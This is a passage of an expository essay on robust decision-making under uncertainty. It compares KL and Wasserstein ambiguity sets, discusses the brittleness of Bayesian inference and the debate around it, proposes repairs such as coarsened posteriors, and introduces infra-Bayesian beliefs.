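In a small Wasserstein ball, the worst distribution instead shifts each outcome slightly in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems*, prove that for a ball of radius δ and order p above 1,

worst case ≈ E[f] + δ·(E[‖∇f‖_*^q])^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

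The gradient ∇f describes how the loss changes as the outcome moves. Its *dual norm* ‖∇f‖_* is the fastest rate at which the loss can rise per unit of ground distance. For a cube measured by its edge, the dual norm is the absolute slope of the loss.

Suppose the seller's belief is uniform over edge lengths from 1 to 2 cm, and the loss is the cube's volume, which averages 3.75 cm³. The worst case in a KL ball of radius 0.01 raises this average by about 0.29 cm³. The increase is the same whether the cubes are described by edge or by volume, because the variance of the loss is the same in all coordinates. The worst case in an order-2 Wasserstein ball raises the average by about 0.075 cm³ if the radius is 0.01 cm of edge, and by 0.01 cm³ if the radius is 0.01 cm³ of volume.

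The two Wasserstein balls have the same effect on this loss only if the volume radius is about 7.5 times the edge radius. If the loss is the edge length instead, the ratio is about 5.6. Matching the radii worked for the 1 cm cube only because all the probability was at one point, where the conversion factor is 3 for every loss. For a belief spread over many sizes, no choice of radii makes the two balls equivalent, even for very small errors.

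The KL and Wasserstein formulas can also rank two bets differently by risk. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn point out that the worst case over a KL ball depends only on how the losses are distributed under the centre, which is not true of a Wasserstein ball. Suppose one loss is the edge length and another zigzags between 1 and 2 with a slope of 100 as the edge grows. Under the flat belief, both losses are uniform on 1 to 2, so every KL ball gives them the same worst case. A small enough order-2 edge ball raises the worst case of the zigzag loss 100 times as much as that of the edge-length loss. An agent whose ruler is slightly inaccurate has good reason to worry more about the zigzag, because a tiny error in the edge can move that loss across its whole range.

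Bartl and colleagues point out that the KL formula does not apply at a point mass, because the variance there is zero, while the Wasserstein formula still gives the slope. Lam's result also requires the loss to have finite exponential moments, which heavy-tailed losses lack.

Small balls have little influence on which action is best. Bartl and colleagues show that, to first order, the agent's worst case is the same whether it keeps an action that was optimal for the estimate or optimises again over the whole ball. (If several actions were optimal, it has to keep the one with the smallest sensitivity.)

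For larger radii, the first-order approximation needs a further term. *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (Sauldubois, 2026) derives it under conditions that strongly concave losses satisfy. The term depends on the curvature of the loss, which depends on the coordinate. A buyer who loses when cubes are small has a loss of −x³, where x is the edge. In terms of the volume v, the same loss is −v, which is linear, so the volume formula needs no correction. With the same flat belief and an order-2 radius of 0.1 cm, the edge formula adds 0.75 without the correction and 0.70 with it.

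### Ground norms as regularizers

In statistics, a worst case over a Wasserstein ball can turn into a familiar technique. Suppose an analyst predicts a quantity y from several inputs x with a linear formula a·x, and judges the coefficients a by the mean squared error. To avoid fitting noise, analysts often add a *regularizer*, a penalty on large coefficients. Jose Blanchet and coauthors showed that a Wasserstein ball produces such a penalty, as Bartl and colleagues explain. Let the ball have order 2 and radius δ, and let its ground metric forbid changes to y and measure changes to the inputs by the norm |z|_r = (Σ|z_i|^r)^(1/r). Then

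worst mean squared error = ( √(mean squared error) + δ·|a|_s )², where 1/r + 1/s = 1

Shifting the inputs by z changes the prediction by a·z, which is at most |a|_s per unit of distance. Shifts with a root-mean-square size of δ can therefore raise the root-mean-square error by at most δ·|a|_s. The increase reaches this maximum when each observation moves in proportion to its existing error.

If the ground norm is Euclidean distance, the penalty is the Euclidean length of a, which is closely related to *ridge regression*. If distance is the largest change in any single input, the penalty is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and the method is the *square-root lasso*. The coefficients (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have a Euclidean length of 5, so ridge regression penalises them equally. The square-root lasso gives them penalties of 7 and 5, so it favours the formula that uses only one input.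 Bartl and colleagues calculate that for uncorrelated inputs on a common scale, a small radius shrinks all coefficients by the same percentage in the ridge case and moves each towards zero by the same amount in the lasso case.

Choosing between two popular methods therefore also means choosing which input errors count as small. The choice of units matters too. If the analyst records an input in millimetres instead of centimetres, its coefficient becomes ten times smaller, and so does its contribution to the lasso penalty. The same physical error in that input is now ten times as large in the ground metric.

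*When Wasserstein DRO Reduces Exactly* (Huang, Li and Mao, 2025) determines when the worst-case risk equals the original risk plus a penalty that is a fixed multiple of the radius. For convex losses, orders above 1 and a class of risk measures that includes expected shortfall, this holds for every centre and radius only if the loss is a maximum of linear pieces whose gradients all have the same dual norm. For example, the loss x₁ + max(x₂, 0)/2 has gradients (1, 0) and (1, 1/2). If the ground norm adds up the absolute changes in the two inputs, the dual norm is the larger entry, which is 1 for both gradients, so the condition holds. Under the Euclidean norm, the gradients have lengths 1 and about 1.12, so it fails.

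### What a sample can guarantee

An agent with N independent observations can centre a ball on the observed frequencies. If the ball contains the true distribution, the true expected loss of any action is at most its worst case over the ball. So if the agent makes the radius large enough for the ball to contain the true distribution with probability 95%, it gets an upper limit on its expected loss that holds with the same probability, even though it used the same data to choose its action.

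KL balls centred on the observed frequencies cannot give this guarantee for a continuous quantity. As Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn explain, every distribution in such a ball gives positive probability to each observed value, while a continuous distribution gives each of them probability zero. The ball therefore never contains the true distribution, however much data the agent collects. A KL ball may still give an approximate confidence limit for a particular expected loss, but the argument for that limit cannot assume that the ball contains the true distribution. Sauldubois cites work by He and Lam that connects expansions of the KL worst case with corrections to such limits.

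Wasserstein balls can contain both discrete and continuous distributions. For order 1, Ramani gives a sufficient radius that shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/2) when each observation is a single number, and to N^(−1/m) when it consists of m numbers, for m of at least 3. Halving the radius then takes four times as much data for one number and 1,024 times as much for ten. The result assumes that the observations are independent draws from the true distribution and that its tails are light, in the sense that

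E[exp(λ‖x‖^a)] is finite for some λ > 0 and a > 1

The radius also depends on this expectation, so an agent needs to know something about the tails to use the formula.

Whether tails are light depends on the ground metric. Suppose the factory can make cubes of any size and the upper tail of the edge length falls off like a normal distribution's. The condition holds for edges with a = 1.5. It fails for volumes, because exp(λv^a) = exp(λx^(3a)) grows much faster than the normal tail shrinks. For the iron buyer, an order-1 edge ball comes with a guarantee, but the worst-case expected volume over it is infinite. An order-1 volume ball has a finite worst case, but this theorem does not give the required radius. The buyer needs a result for heavier tails or a limit on the size of the cubes. In van Fraassen's factory, where edges are at most 2 cm, the condition holds for both metrics.

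Researchers have several ways to reduce the data these guarantees require. Chaouach and colleagues describe work that adapts the radius to a single decision problem, so that higher dimensions no longer slow its shrinking. They note that the slowdown returns when an agent makes many decisions under the same uncertainty, as a controller does when it repeatedly plans ahead. For such cases, they use the independence of parts of the uncertainty to give each part its own limit on movement. With ten independent measurements, each limit can shrink at the rate for a single number.

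*Distributionally Robust Optimization over Wasserstein Balls with i.i.d. Structure* (Kharitenko, Fochesato and colleagues, 2025) also requires the parts to share a single distribution. Suppose two measurements are estimated to have no error, but the agent allows each a mean squared error of up to ρ. The agent's loss is half the squared difference between the two errors. If the errors are independent and have the same distribution, the worst expected loss is ρ. Without these requirements, the corresponding ball also includes beliefs under which the errors are always equal and opposite, which raises the worst expected loss to 2ρ. The smaller set is less conservative but harder to compute with, because a mixture of two such product distributions is usually not a product distribution.

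### Choosing the divergence or the order

Gao and Kleywegt's main argument against KL balls rests on a comparison of the grey-level histograms of three images. The first is a camera's low-contrast picture of a scene, in which the black pixels are a little too light and the white ones a little too dark. The second is the true image, and the third is a pathological version too dark to show much detail. The KL divergence from the camera's histogram is 5.05 for the true image and only 2.33 for the dark one. Any KL ball around the camera's histogram that includes the true image therefore also includes the dark one, so the decision has to guard against an error that this camera does not make. The order-1 Wasserstein distances are 30.7 for the true image and 84.0 for the dark one, so a Wasserstein ball can include the true image and exclude the dark one.

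The example is persuasive for cameras, because their errors turn a shade of grey into a similar shade. It is less persuasive when outcomes have no meaningful distances between them, as when the outcome is which supplier delivered a cube. The agent would then have to invent a ground metric, and using a KL ball would not discard anything the agent knew. The objection that a KL ball contains only distributions on the observed values applies only when the centre is discrete. A KL ball around a normal distribution contains many other continuous distributions.

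An agent that chooses a Wasserstein ball must also choose its order. *A General Wasserstein Framework for Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Li and Mao, 2022) describes a trade-off. At a given radius, a higher order gives a smaller ball whose members stay closer to the data, which leads to a less conservative decision. But a ball of order 2 or more around a set of observations excludes every distribution with infinite variance, however large its radius, so it cannot contain the true distribution of an investment's returns if that distribution is so heavy-tailed. In the limit of infinite order, no probability can move further than the radius.

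Li and Mao propose distances that replace the average length of a move with a coherent risk measure of the length, such as expected shortfall. At the 90% level, the distance is the average length of the longest 10% of moves, under the transport plan that makes this average smallest. If we start from certainty and move a probability of 0.001 a distance of 1,000 cm while the rest stays put, the average move is 1 cm, but the expected-shortfall distance is 10 cm.

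| Distance | Size of the move (cm) |
|---|---|
| Wasserstein, order 1 | 1 |
| Expected shortfall of moves, 90% level | 10 |
| Wasserstein, order 2 | 31.6 |
| Wasserstein, infinite order | 1,000 |

The new distance penalises rare, long moves more than the order-1 distance does, and it stays finite for distributions with infinite variance. But the iron buyer's worst expected volume under the edge metric is still infinite. The average of the longest 10% of moves is at most ten times the overall average, so each ball in the new distance contains a smaller order-1 ball.

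### Decisions in stages

A *Markov decision process* is a standard model of decisions made in sequence. At each stage, the agent observes a state and chooses an action, and the next state depends on the current state, the action and a random disturbance. In the robust version, the agent does not know the distribution of the disturbance, so it plans for the worst distribution in a ball around the empirical distribution of the disturbances it has observed.

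Ramani's results for such problems rest on three requirements for the distance.

- **Compactness.** The balls must be weakly compact, so that a standard equation characterises the optimal policy.
- **Weak convergence.** When the distance between two sequences of distributions tends to zero, their bounded Lipschitz distance must too. This is the largest difference in expectation among payoffs whose maximum size and steepest slope add up to at most 1, and it generates the weak topology.
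- **Coverage.** For any desired confidence, there must be a radius at which the ball contains the truth with that probability.

If the first two requirements hold and the radius shrinks to zero as data accumulate, the robust policy's cost converges to the lowest possible cost. If compactness and coverage hold, the worst-case cost is an upper bound on the policy's true cost at the chosen confidence level, for any sample size. All seven distances that Ramani considers meet the weak-convergence requirement, but their coverage results differ.

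| Distance | Coverage result |
|---|---|
| Total variation, Hellinger | for finitely many possible disturbances |
| KL, χ² (the average squared difference of the density ratio from 1) | approximate only |
| Wasserstein, bounded Lipschitz, Prokhorov | for continuous disturbances with light tails |

Ramani also shows why an agent might want to use a ball of distributions. In one small example, an agent plans as if the observed frequencies were the true probabilities. The probability that the plan's loss is no greater than the agent predicted is 1/2 for every odd sample size and at most 3/4 for every even one.

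The comparison assumes bounded costs, which rules out infinite worst cases, so it does not settle the choice for an agent with unbounded losses. The results on how fast costs converge also depend on the ground metric, because they require the costs and the next state to change at a limited rate per unit of distance. A cost equal to a cube's edge length meets this condition under the edge metric, but not under the volume metric if cubes can be arbitrarily small, because the rate at which the edge changes with volume increases without limit as the volume approaches 0.

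More data also cannot correct for sampling from the wrong distribution. If an engineer collects disturbances from a simulator and uses the resulting policy on a real machine, Ramani's bound on the excess cost includes a term proportional to the bounded Lipschitz distance between the distributions of simulated and real disturbances. Running the simulator longer does not shrink this term.

When an agent learns something between stages, two distributions over sequences can also be close in Wasserstein distance but offer very different expected profits. Suppose a share costs $100 today and will cost $90 or $110 tomorrow with equal probability. In a second market, tomorrow's prices are the same, but today's price is $100.01 if the share is about to rise and $99.99 if it is about to fall. The order-1 Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of price histories is 1 cent. But a trader who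 can buy or sell after seeing today's price expects to make nothing in the first market and about $10 a share in the second.

Sauldubois also works with the *adapted Wasserstein distance*, which other researchers introduced to prevent such jumps. It allows only transport plans that do not use future information. Under this distance, the two markets are about $10 apart, because a plan must match today's prices before using tomorrow's.

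A trader in the second market who plans for the worst case will therefore reach different conclusions with the two distances. An ordinary ball with a radius of 1 cent includes the first market, where the profit disappears, but an adapted ball of the same radius does not. If price quotes can be wrong by a cent, the profit is fragile, and the ordinary ball correctly shows this. But a trader who has exact quotes and is unsure only about how prices will move from here would, by using the ordinary ball, be planning for a quoting error that cannot happen.

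## When small changes to a Bayesian model reverse its conclusions

An agent that has chosen a ball of distributions can plan for the worst of them before it sees more data. Once it updates by Bayes' rule, it also needs its conclusions to be robust to small changes in its assumptions. Two agents who start from nearly the same assumptions and see the same data should end up with nearly the same beliefs. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) proved in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* that this can fail as badly as possible when outcomes are continuous and "nearly the same" means a small total variation or Prokhorov distance. They call this effect *brittleness*.

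### Errors in the weights

A Bayesian *model* consists of a family of hypotheses, each specifying a probability distribution for the data, and a prior that assigns weights to the hypotheses. For a coin, the hypotheses are its possible biases. Small errors in the weights have a limited effect on the model's conclusions when the data are fixed.

Suppose two priors over the same hypotheses are η apart in total variation. Let m be the overall probability of the observed data under the first prior, and let L be the highest probability that any single hypothesis gives the data. The two updated beliefs are then at most η·L/m apart. For any event, the difference between its updated probabilities is 1/m times the difference between the two priors' expectations of a function whose values span at most L.

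For a flat prior over a coin's bias, L/m is about 2.9 after 3 heads in 10 tosses and about 28 after 300 heads in 1,000. An error of 0.001 in the prior can therefore move the posterior by at most 0.003 in the first case and 0.028 in the second. Sprungk (2019) proved bounds of this kind for the total variation, Hellinger and Wasserstein distances in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*. These bounds allow a more concentrated posterior to be more sensitive to the prior, as the coin's posterior is after 1,000 tosses. Cvetković and Lie (2025) added lower bounds in *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors*.

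Stability also depends on the topology. Suppose a sensor reports only whether a cutting machine's setting is above 1 cm, and a prior divides its weight equally between settings of 1 + 1/n cm and 1.8 cm. After the report "above", each setting still has probability 1/2. As n grows, these priors converge weakly to one that divides its weight equally between 1 cm and 1.8 cm, but under that prior the same report gives 1.8 cm probability 1. The posteriors don't converge to this one because the likelihood jumps at 1 cm. If the likelihood is a bounded continuous function of the hypothesis and its expectation under the limiting prior is positive, weakly converging priors lead to weakly converging posteriors, because Bayes' rule then uses only expectations of bounded continuous functions. *Qualitative Robustness in Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi and Scovel, 2016) cites work by Basu, Jammalamadaka and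 Liu on Hampel-style robustness for Bayesian inference from a single sample.

### Errors in the hypotheses

Brittleness arises when the error is in the hypotheses themselves. Let μ(θ) be the distribution that hypothesis θ specifies for a single observation. The agent makes n observations with precision δ, so it learns only that each outcome i is within δ of a reading xᵢ. Call this event B. Let Φ be the quantity the agent wants to estimate, such as the mean of the true distribution.

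The theorem's main condition is that the highest probability any hypothesis assigns to any interval of radius δ shrinks to 0 as δ does. Most models of continuous quantities meet it.

Now choose a radius α > 0, and admit every model that keeps the prior weights but replaces each μ(θ) with distributions less than α away in total variation or Prokhorov distance. Then there is a precision δ(α) > 0 such that, for every δ below δ(α), every n and every set of readings,

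inf E[Φ | B] ≤ min Φ  and  sup E[Φ | B] ≥ max Φ

The infimum and supremum are over the admitted models, and the minimum and maximum are over the original hypotheses, leaving out any set with zero prior weight. Mixtures of admitted models are also admitted, so every value in between is available. However much data the agent has, it could reach almost any conclusion its hypotheses allow by using some model within α of its own.

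A companion paper, *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013), reaches a similar result without using a distance. Suppose an agent wants to estimate the mean of an unknown distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. The agent has a joint belief about the first k moments, E[X], E[X²], ..., E[X^k], and admits every prior that agrees with this belief. If the belief has a density over the possible moments, then for every k, the lowest and highest posterior estimates of the mean tend to 0 and 1 as δ shrinks.

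How small δ must be is another matter. *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013), by Owhadi and Scovel, considers a uniform belief over the possible moments, under which the prior estimate of the mean is 1/2. After one observation, the highest posterior estimate is at least

1 − 4e·(2kδ/e)^(1/(2k+1))

With one known moment, a precision of about one part in a million guarantees a value of 0.9. With ten, the formula requires a precision of about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which no instrument could reach. Brittleness might occur at a coarser precision than the formula requires, but Owhadi and colleagues read the formula as a sign that, at a fixed precision, enough moment constraints would remove the brittleness. Owhadi and Scovel also point out that a lack of compactness does not cause brittleness, since distributions on this interval form a compact space in the weak topology.

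### A gap around the reading

Owhadi and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a single observation between 0 and 1, which could be a cube's edge as a fraction of the largest possible edge. Each θ between 0 and 1 specifies the density

f(x, θ) = (1 − θ)(1 + 1/θ)(1 − x)^(1/θ) + θ(1 + 1/(1 − θ))·x^(1/(1 − θ))

This mixes a density that favours small values with one that favours large values. When θ is close to 1, nearly all the probability is near x = 1. The prior is flat over θ and the reading is in the middle, at 1/2, so the estimated mean is 1/2 both before and after the reading.

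Suppose we change the model only near the reading. For every θ below 0.999, we multiply the density by 10⁻⁹ inside a gap 0.001 wide around x = 1/2, then rescale it slightly so that it still integrates to 1. We leave the hypotheses with θ of at least 0.999 unchanged. If the measurement is precise enough to place the outcome inside the gap, the data are now nearly impossible under all the altered hypotheses. The posterior probability of the unaltered ones rises from about one in a million to 99.9%, and the estimated mean rises from 1/2 to above 0.99. A mirror-image change, which leaves only the hypotheses with the smallest values of θ unaltered, would bring the estimated mean close to 0.

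At θ = 1/2, where the gap removes the most probability, the original and altered distributions compare as follows.

| Measure of difference | Value |
|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.00075 |
| Prokhorov | at most 0.00075 |
| Wasserstein, order 1 | 0.0002 |
| KL, original relative to altered | 0.015 |
| KL, altered relative to original | 0.00075 |
| Largest ratio of densities | about 1 billion |

Only the last row shows a large change. The other rows average the difference over all outcomes, very few of which are in the gap. Bayes' rule uses the likelihood only at the observed outcome, which is in the gap.

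More data do not prevent the reversal, because a gap around a single observation is enough to cause it. The likelihood of n independent observations is the product of their individual likelihoods, so making any one of them nearly impossible makes the whole record nearly impossible. The precision the theorem requires therefore doesn't depend on n. If no density in a model exceeds 2 per cm, an interval of radius δ has a probability of at most 4δ, so for α = 0.01 the gap fits around a reading if the precision is finer than 0.0025 cm.

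In van Fraassen's cube factory, describing the cubes by volume instead of edge length doesn't remove the brittleness either, though it changes the required precision. The two metrics share a topology, and a gap removes the same probability in both descriptions.

### Where conclusions stay stable

A coin toss has only two outcomes, so a small change to its model cannot open a narrow gap in the probability around the observed data. Owhadi and colleagues describe a bag of 102 coins, of which one always lands heads and the other 101 are fair. Someone draws a coin at random and tosses ten heads in a row. The probability that it is the coin that always lands heads is 1/(1 + 101/1,024), or 0.91. Now suppose the agent believes the bag holds 100 coins, with 99 of them fair, when it actually holds 102 and the 101 ordinary coins land heads 49% of the time. The agent's answer is 0.912, and the correct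 one is 0.925. Making ten heads nearly impossible for the ordinary coins would require changing their probability of heads by almost 1/2.

Conclusions are also stable when only a few numbers in the prior are uncertain. Suppose an agent's prior over a coin's bias is a beta distribution, with density proportional to θ^(a−1)·(1 − θ)^(b−1), and the agent knows only that a and b are between 0.5 and 2. After 300 heads in 1,000 tosses, its probability for heads on the next toss is between 0.2998 and 0.3012. This stability depends on the limits on a and b. An agent whose credal set admits Dirichlet priors of every strength s never learns, even though that set also has finitely many parameters.

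The strictest test of closeness compares likelihoods by their ratio. Suppose an altered model changes the probability of the observed data by at most a factor of c, in either direction, under every hypothesis. Then the posterior odds between any two hypotheses change by at most a factor of c². With c = 1.01, posterior odds that were even stay within about 1.02 to 1. The model with the gap fails this test by a factor of a billion.

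KL divergence gives weaker protection, and its usefulness depends on whether it is applied to the prior weights or to the hypotheses. For a fixed set of data, as Owhadi and Scovel note, posterior estimates are robust to errors in the prior weights measured by KL divergence. But the table shows that a gap in the hypotheses can have a small KL divergence in both directions, and a narrower gap has a smaller one. A finite KL divergence excludes gaps where the density is exactly zero, but not gaps where it is tiny. Owhadi and colleagues also question relying on KL divergence because no finite amount of discrete data can confirm that two continuous distributions are close in it, and because in models of whole functions, such as solutions to equations in physics, most pairs of distributions are infinitely far apart.

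### The trade-off with learning

Owhadi and colleagues test whether limiting how much the probability of the data can vary between hypotheses prevents brittleness. Their example is an unknown distribution over the interval from 0 to 1. The distribution's mean is 3/8 when averaged over the agent's prior, and the agent wants to estimate the probability of an outcome of at least 3/4.

Before any data, the highest possible estimate is 1/2. The prior that reaches it gives equal weight to two hypotheses, one with all its probability at 3/4 and the other with all of it at 0. Now require every hypothesis to give the data a probability within a factor c of some reference value. The worst prior makes the data c times as probable as the reference under a hypothesis close to the first, and 1/c times as probable under one close to the second. This turns even odds into c² to 1, so for very precise measurements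 the highest posterior estimate is

1/(1 + 1/c²)

If c is 1, the data are equally probable under every hypothesis, so the agent learns nothing and the estimate stays at 1/2. The estimate can reach 0.8 if c is 2, and 0.99 if c is 10. If the agent instead knows the probability of each observation to within a factor γ, then c is γⁿ after n observations. With γ = 1.01, the highest estimate is 0.88 after 100 observations and 0.99995 after 500.

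Owhadi and colleagues conclude that learning and robustness are antagonistic. I think the example supports a narrower claim. An agent learns from differences between likelihoods, and the agent in the example is vulnerable because its assumptions don't determine which hypotheses get high likelihoods. An agent with good reasons for its likelihoods, such as a tested model of its measuring instrument, can assign hypotheses likelihoods that differ by large factors and still be uncertain about each likelihood by only a small factor.

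### Priors that decide the limit

These results keep the data fixed. Owhadi and Scovel instead treated the data as random. They adapted Hampel's definition of robustness to ask whether, with a large sample, a small change in the prior usually leaves the updated belief nearly the same. Their main results assume a fixed set of hypotheses, one of which is true, so only the prior weights on those hypotheses can be wrong.

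Suppose a coin has a true bias of 0.3. Ann's prior is flat over biases from 0.5 to 1. Ben's is the same, except that it moves 0.001 of the probability to biases between 0.25 and 0.35. The two priors are 0.001 apart in total variation. After 30 heads in 100 tosses, Ben is about 99% sure that the bias is between 0.25 and 0.35, while Ann is still certain that it is at least 0.5. As the tosses continue, Ben's belief converges to 0.3 and Ann's to 0.5.

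Under standard conditions, an agent's belief converges to the truth if its prior gives some weight, however little, to every KL neighbourhood of the true hypothesis. A change to the prior that is tiny in total variation can remove that weight, and Owhadi and Scovel prove that inference is therefore not robust over the class of priors that meet this condition. They find that inference is robust in their sense when KL divergence measures the change in the prior. The change from Ann's prior to Ben's is not small by that measure, because the KL divergence of Ben's prior from Ann's is infinite. The direction matters, because the divergence of Ann's prior from Ben's is only 0.001.

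Giving weight to every hypothesis helps if the range of hypotheses is bounded. If it is unbounded, every prior must give almost no weight to some region, and a small change can remove that weight. For bounded ranges, Owhadi and Scovel give a limit on how much any prior can change while updated beliefs stay close. Let N be the smallest number of balls of radius 2ε needed to cover the range. Updated beliefs stay within ε of each other only if the change in the prior is less than 1/N.

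For a coin's bias and ε = 0.01, N is 26, so no prior is robust to a change of 1/26 or more. With ten parameters between 0 and 1, and distance defined as the largest difference in any one of them, N is 26¹⁰, or more than 100 trillion. The metric on the hypotheses therefore affects how robust a prior can be. Owhadi and Scovel suggest that the most robust prior spreads its weight as uniformly as possible, where uniformity is measured with that metric.

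### The objection that the models fit the data too well

The best-known criticism of the brittleness theorem is *Is Bayesian inference "brittle"?* (2013), a report by Timothy Wallstrom and David Higdon of Los Alamos National Laboratory, available in the US Department of Energy's OSTI archive. They accept the mathematics but deny it shows that Bayesian inference breaks down, because the models that produce the extreme conclusions depend on the data.

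One example uses a family of beta distributions on the interval from 0 to 1, each with mean θ, and four observations: 0.15, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.40. The true value of θ is 0.30, and a flat prior gives an estimate of 0.26. The estimate rises above 0.99 if every distribution with θ below 0.99 is altered to have zero density around each of the four observations. The remaining distributions fit the data very poorly. At θ = 0.99, the probability that all four observations are at most 0.40 is about 10⁻³⁸. But the altered distributions give the data probability zero, so the posterior puts all its weight on the remaining ones.

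Wallstrom and Higdon argue that nobody would know where to put the gaps before seeing the data or find them plausible afterwards. They make the same complaint about the result for moments. In their version, which fixes only the mean, every observation has exactly the same value under most hypotheses, so any two different observations rule those hypotheses out. They then alter the few hypotheses with means close to 1 so that each gives a small probability to the observed values. With a million observations, all below 0.1, the estimated mean can still exceed 0.99.

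Owhadi and colleagues reply that this kind of sensitivity analysis looks for the extreme posterior values after the data have arrived, so the worst prior always depends on the data. Rejecting their examples for that reason would mean rejecting the method, even when its results are reassuring. They compare the result to dilation, in which new evidence widens a credal set. They also argue that the strange-looking models show directions in which inference is unstable, and that an ordinary model can be sensitive in the same directions.

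The reply is right about the method, but it doesn't show that such errors are likely. If someone had to place the 0.001-wide gap before the observation, the outcome would fall inside it with a probability of at most about 0.00075 under the original model. The risk grows with the number of observations. If the density in the gap is exactly zero and the original hypothesis θ = 1/2 is true, the probability that at least one of 1,000 observations falls inside is 0.53, and a single such observation permanently rules out the altered hypotheses. Over many observations, a model that wrongly rules out a narrow range of outcomes is therefore dangerous even if nobody designed it to fit the data.

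### The objection to the distances

The statistician Christian Hennig raised a related objection in comments on *When Bayesian Inference Shatters* (Owhadi and Scovel, 2013), a plain-language account of the results. Total variation and Prokhorov balls contain strange distributions that exclude particular data sets under some hypotheses and not under others. Owhadi and Scovel had argued in that account that closeness in total variation is relevant because no realistic amount of data could distinguish two models that are 10⁻⁹ apart. This supports using the distance to describe what data can rule out, but an agent's reasons for a model often go beyond such data. For example, an agent may know that errors in a ruler vary smoothly, which rules out gaps without any statistical test.

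Hennig returned to the subject in comments on Owhadi and Scovel's *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (2015), an update on the work. A sensible Bayesian could avoid a prior like Ann's, because it gives no weight to a serious candidate for the truth. Owhadi and Scovel agreed that a prior is robust if it gives weight to every neighbourhood in a bounded range of hypotheses that includes the truth. If the truth is outside the model, however, even a smooth, sensible-looking prior can be fragile, because moving a little weight onto the truth changes what the agent's belief converges to.

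Their other answer was that programs often approximate a posterior by random sampling and then use the result as the next prior, as a climate model might when it updates repeatedly. The approximation usually converges in total variation at best. If the hypotheses stay fixed, the bound η·L/m limits how much the error can grow at each update. With L/m equal to 3 at each of five updates, an initial error of 0.001 could grow to as much as 0.243. This seems to me their most practical argument, because numerical errors occur whether or not anyone would choose the resulting prior.

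The dispute didn't end in agreement. Wasserman (2013), in *Wasserman on Wasserman*, called these challenges to Bayesian inference unanswered. Evans wrote in a review for *Mathematical Reviews* (MR3407720) that estimates can perform as badly as possible, depending on the class of priors and how robustness is measured. That seems the fairest reading, and it means the agent has to justify both the class of priors and the measure of robustness.

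### Repairs

Owhadi and colleagues suggest using coarser models when information is limited. If an inspector sorts readings into bins that each have a probability of at least 0.05, a change of 0.001 in total variation alters each bin's probability by at most 2% of its value. After ten readings, the likelihood of the record changes by at most about 22%. This approach still measures closeness by total variation, but it removes the very improbable events that let small changes have large effects. However, the inspector can't learn about differences within a bin, and the guarantee weakens as readings accumulate.

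Jeffrey Miller and David Dunson's *coarsened posterior* conditions on the model having produced idealised data whose frequencies are close to those observed, whereas ordinary updating assumes that the model produced exactly the observed data. Miller and Dunson allow various measures of closeness, but their most convenient version uses KL divergence with an exponentially distributed tolerance. This is approximately equivalent to raising the likelihood of n observations to the power a/(a + n), where a larger a means more trust in the model.

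With a = 100 and a thousand coin tosses, the likelihood is raised to the power 1/11, so the tosses count as about 91. After 300 heads, the standard deviation of an agent's belief about the bias is then 0.047 instead of 0.014, and it no longer shrinks to zero as tosses accumulate. With the same power, a gap that would have lowered the likelihood by a factor of a billion lowers it by a factor of only about 7. But for a single observation the power is 100/101, which hardly helps, and zero raised to any positive power is still zero. If one instead conditions on closeness in Wasserstein distance, even a gap of zero density has little effect, because the idealised data can fall just beside it.

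*Robust Probabilistic Inference via a Constrained Transport Metric* (Chakraborty, Bhattacharya and Pati, 2026) describes D-BETEL, a method that builds a Wasserstein-type distance into the likelihood.

1. Give the observations weights w₁, …, wₙ that sum to 1, and choose them to be as equal as possible (strictly, to have the highest entropy) while the weighted data stay within a distance ε of F_θ.
2. Multiply the weights together, and use the product as the likelihood of θ.
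3. Multiply by the prior and rescale, as in Bayes' rule.

Suppose a working model assumes that every cube has the same edge length θ. Nine cubes measure 1 cm and one measures 2 cm, and the limit ε is 0.05 cm in order-1 Wasserstein distance. For θ = 1 cm, the method can meet the limit by reducing the weight of the 2 cm cube from 0.1 to 0.05, and the likelihood is 81% of its maximum. For θ = 1.04 cm, it has to reduce that weight to about 0.01, and the likelihood falls to 25% of its maximum. For θ = 1.1 cm, the average of the readings, no weights meet the limit, so the method excludes that value. One bad reading therefore has little influence on the estimate.

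Chakraborty and colleagues need a meaningful distance between a discrete set of observations and a continuous distribution, so they rule out KL divergence, total variation and Hellinger distance. They modify the order-2 Wasserstein distance to make it easier to compute. The first part of the modified distance restricts the transport plans to a convenient class, and so compares only means and covariances. The second part adds one-dimensional Wasserstein distances to capture differences in the tails. In their *Contributed Discussion*, Gaffi and Franzolini (2026) describe the method as a compromise between robustness and interpretability.

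A narrow gap in F_θ barely changes its Wasserstein distance from the data, so the gap alone can't make a record nearly impossible. But the agent now needs a ground metric and a radius. If the agent measures cubes by volume instead of side length, the odd cube is 7 cm³ from the others rather than 1 cm. The radius that matches for small errors around 1 cm is 0.15 cm³, so the largest weight the odd cube can have at θ = 1 cm falls from 0.05 to about 0.02. An agent that measures by volume will therefore discount the same reading more heavily.

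## Infra-Bayesian beliefs and the move from a metric to a topology

Repairs such as the coarsened posterior help an agent whose model is slightly wrong. An agent learning about the physical world has a larger problem, because an exact description of its surroundings would be far too big to use. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) give the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe the robot's own movements fairly well, but only a set of distributions can describe the people around it, who may also react to what it did earlier.

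*Infra-Bayesianism* is a theory of learning for such agents, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel (who posts as Diffractor) set out in 2020. The entry on it in nLab, a mathematics wiki, describes its setting as nonrealizable, meaning that the true distribution need not be among the agent's models. The theory's hypotheses can leave part of the world unspecified. Suppose every second cube from a factory is the same size as the one before it, and the other sizes follow no pattern the agent could represent. The agent can still represent the hypothesis that the cubes come in matching pairs as the credal set of all distributions under which they do. It then judges each plan by its worst expected payoff over the set.

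### Measures with offsets

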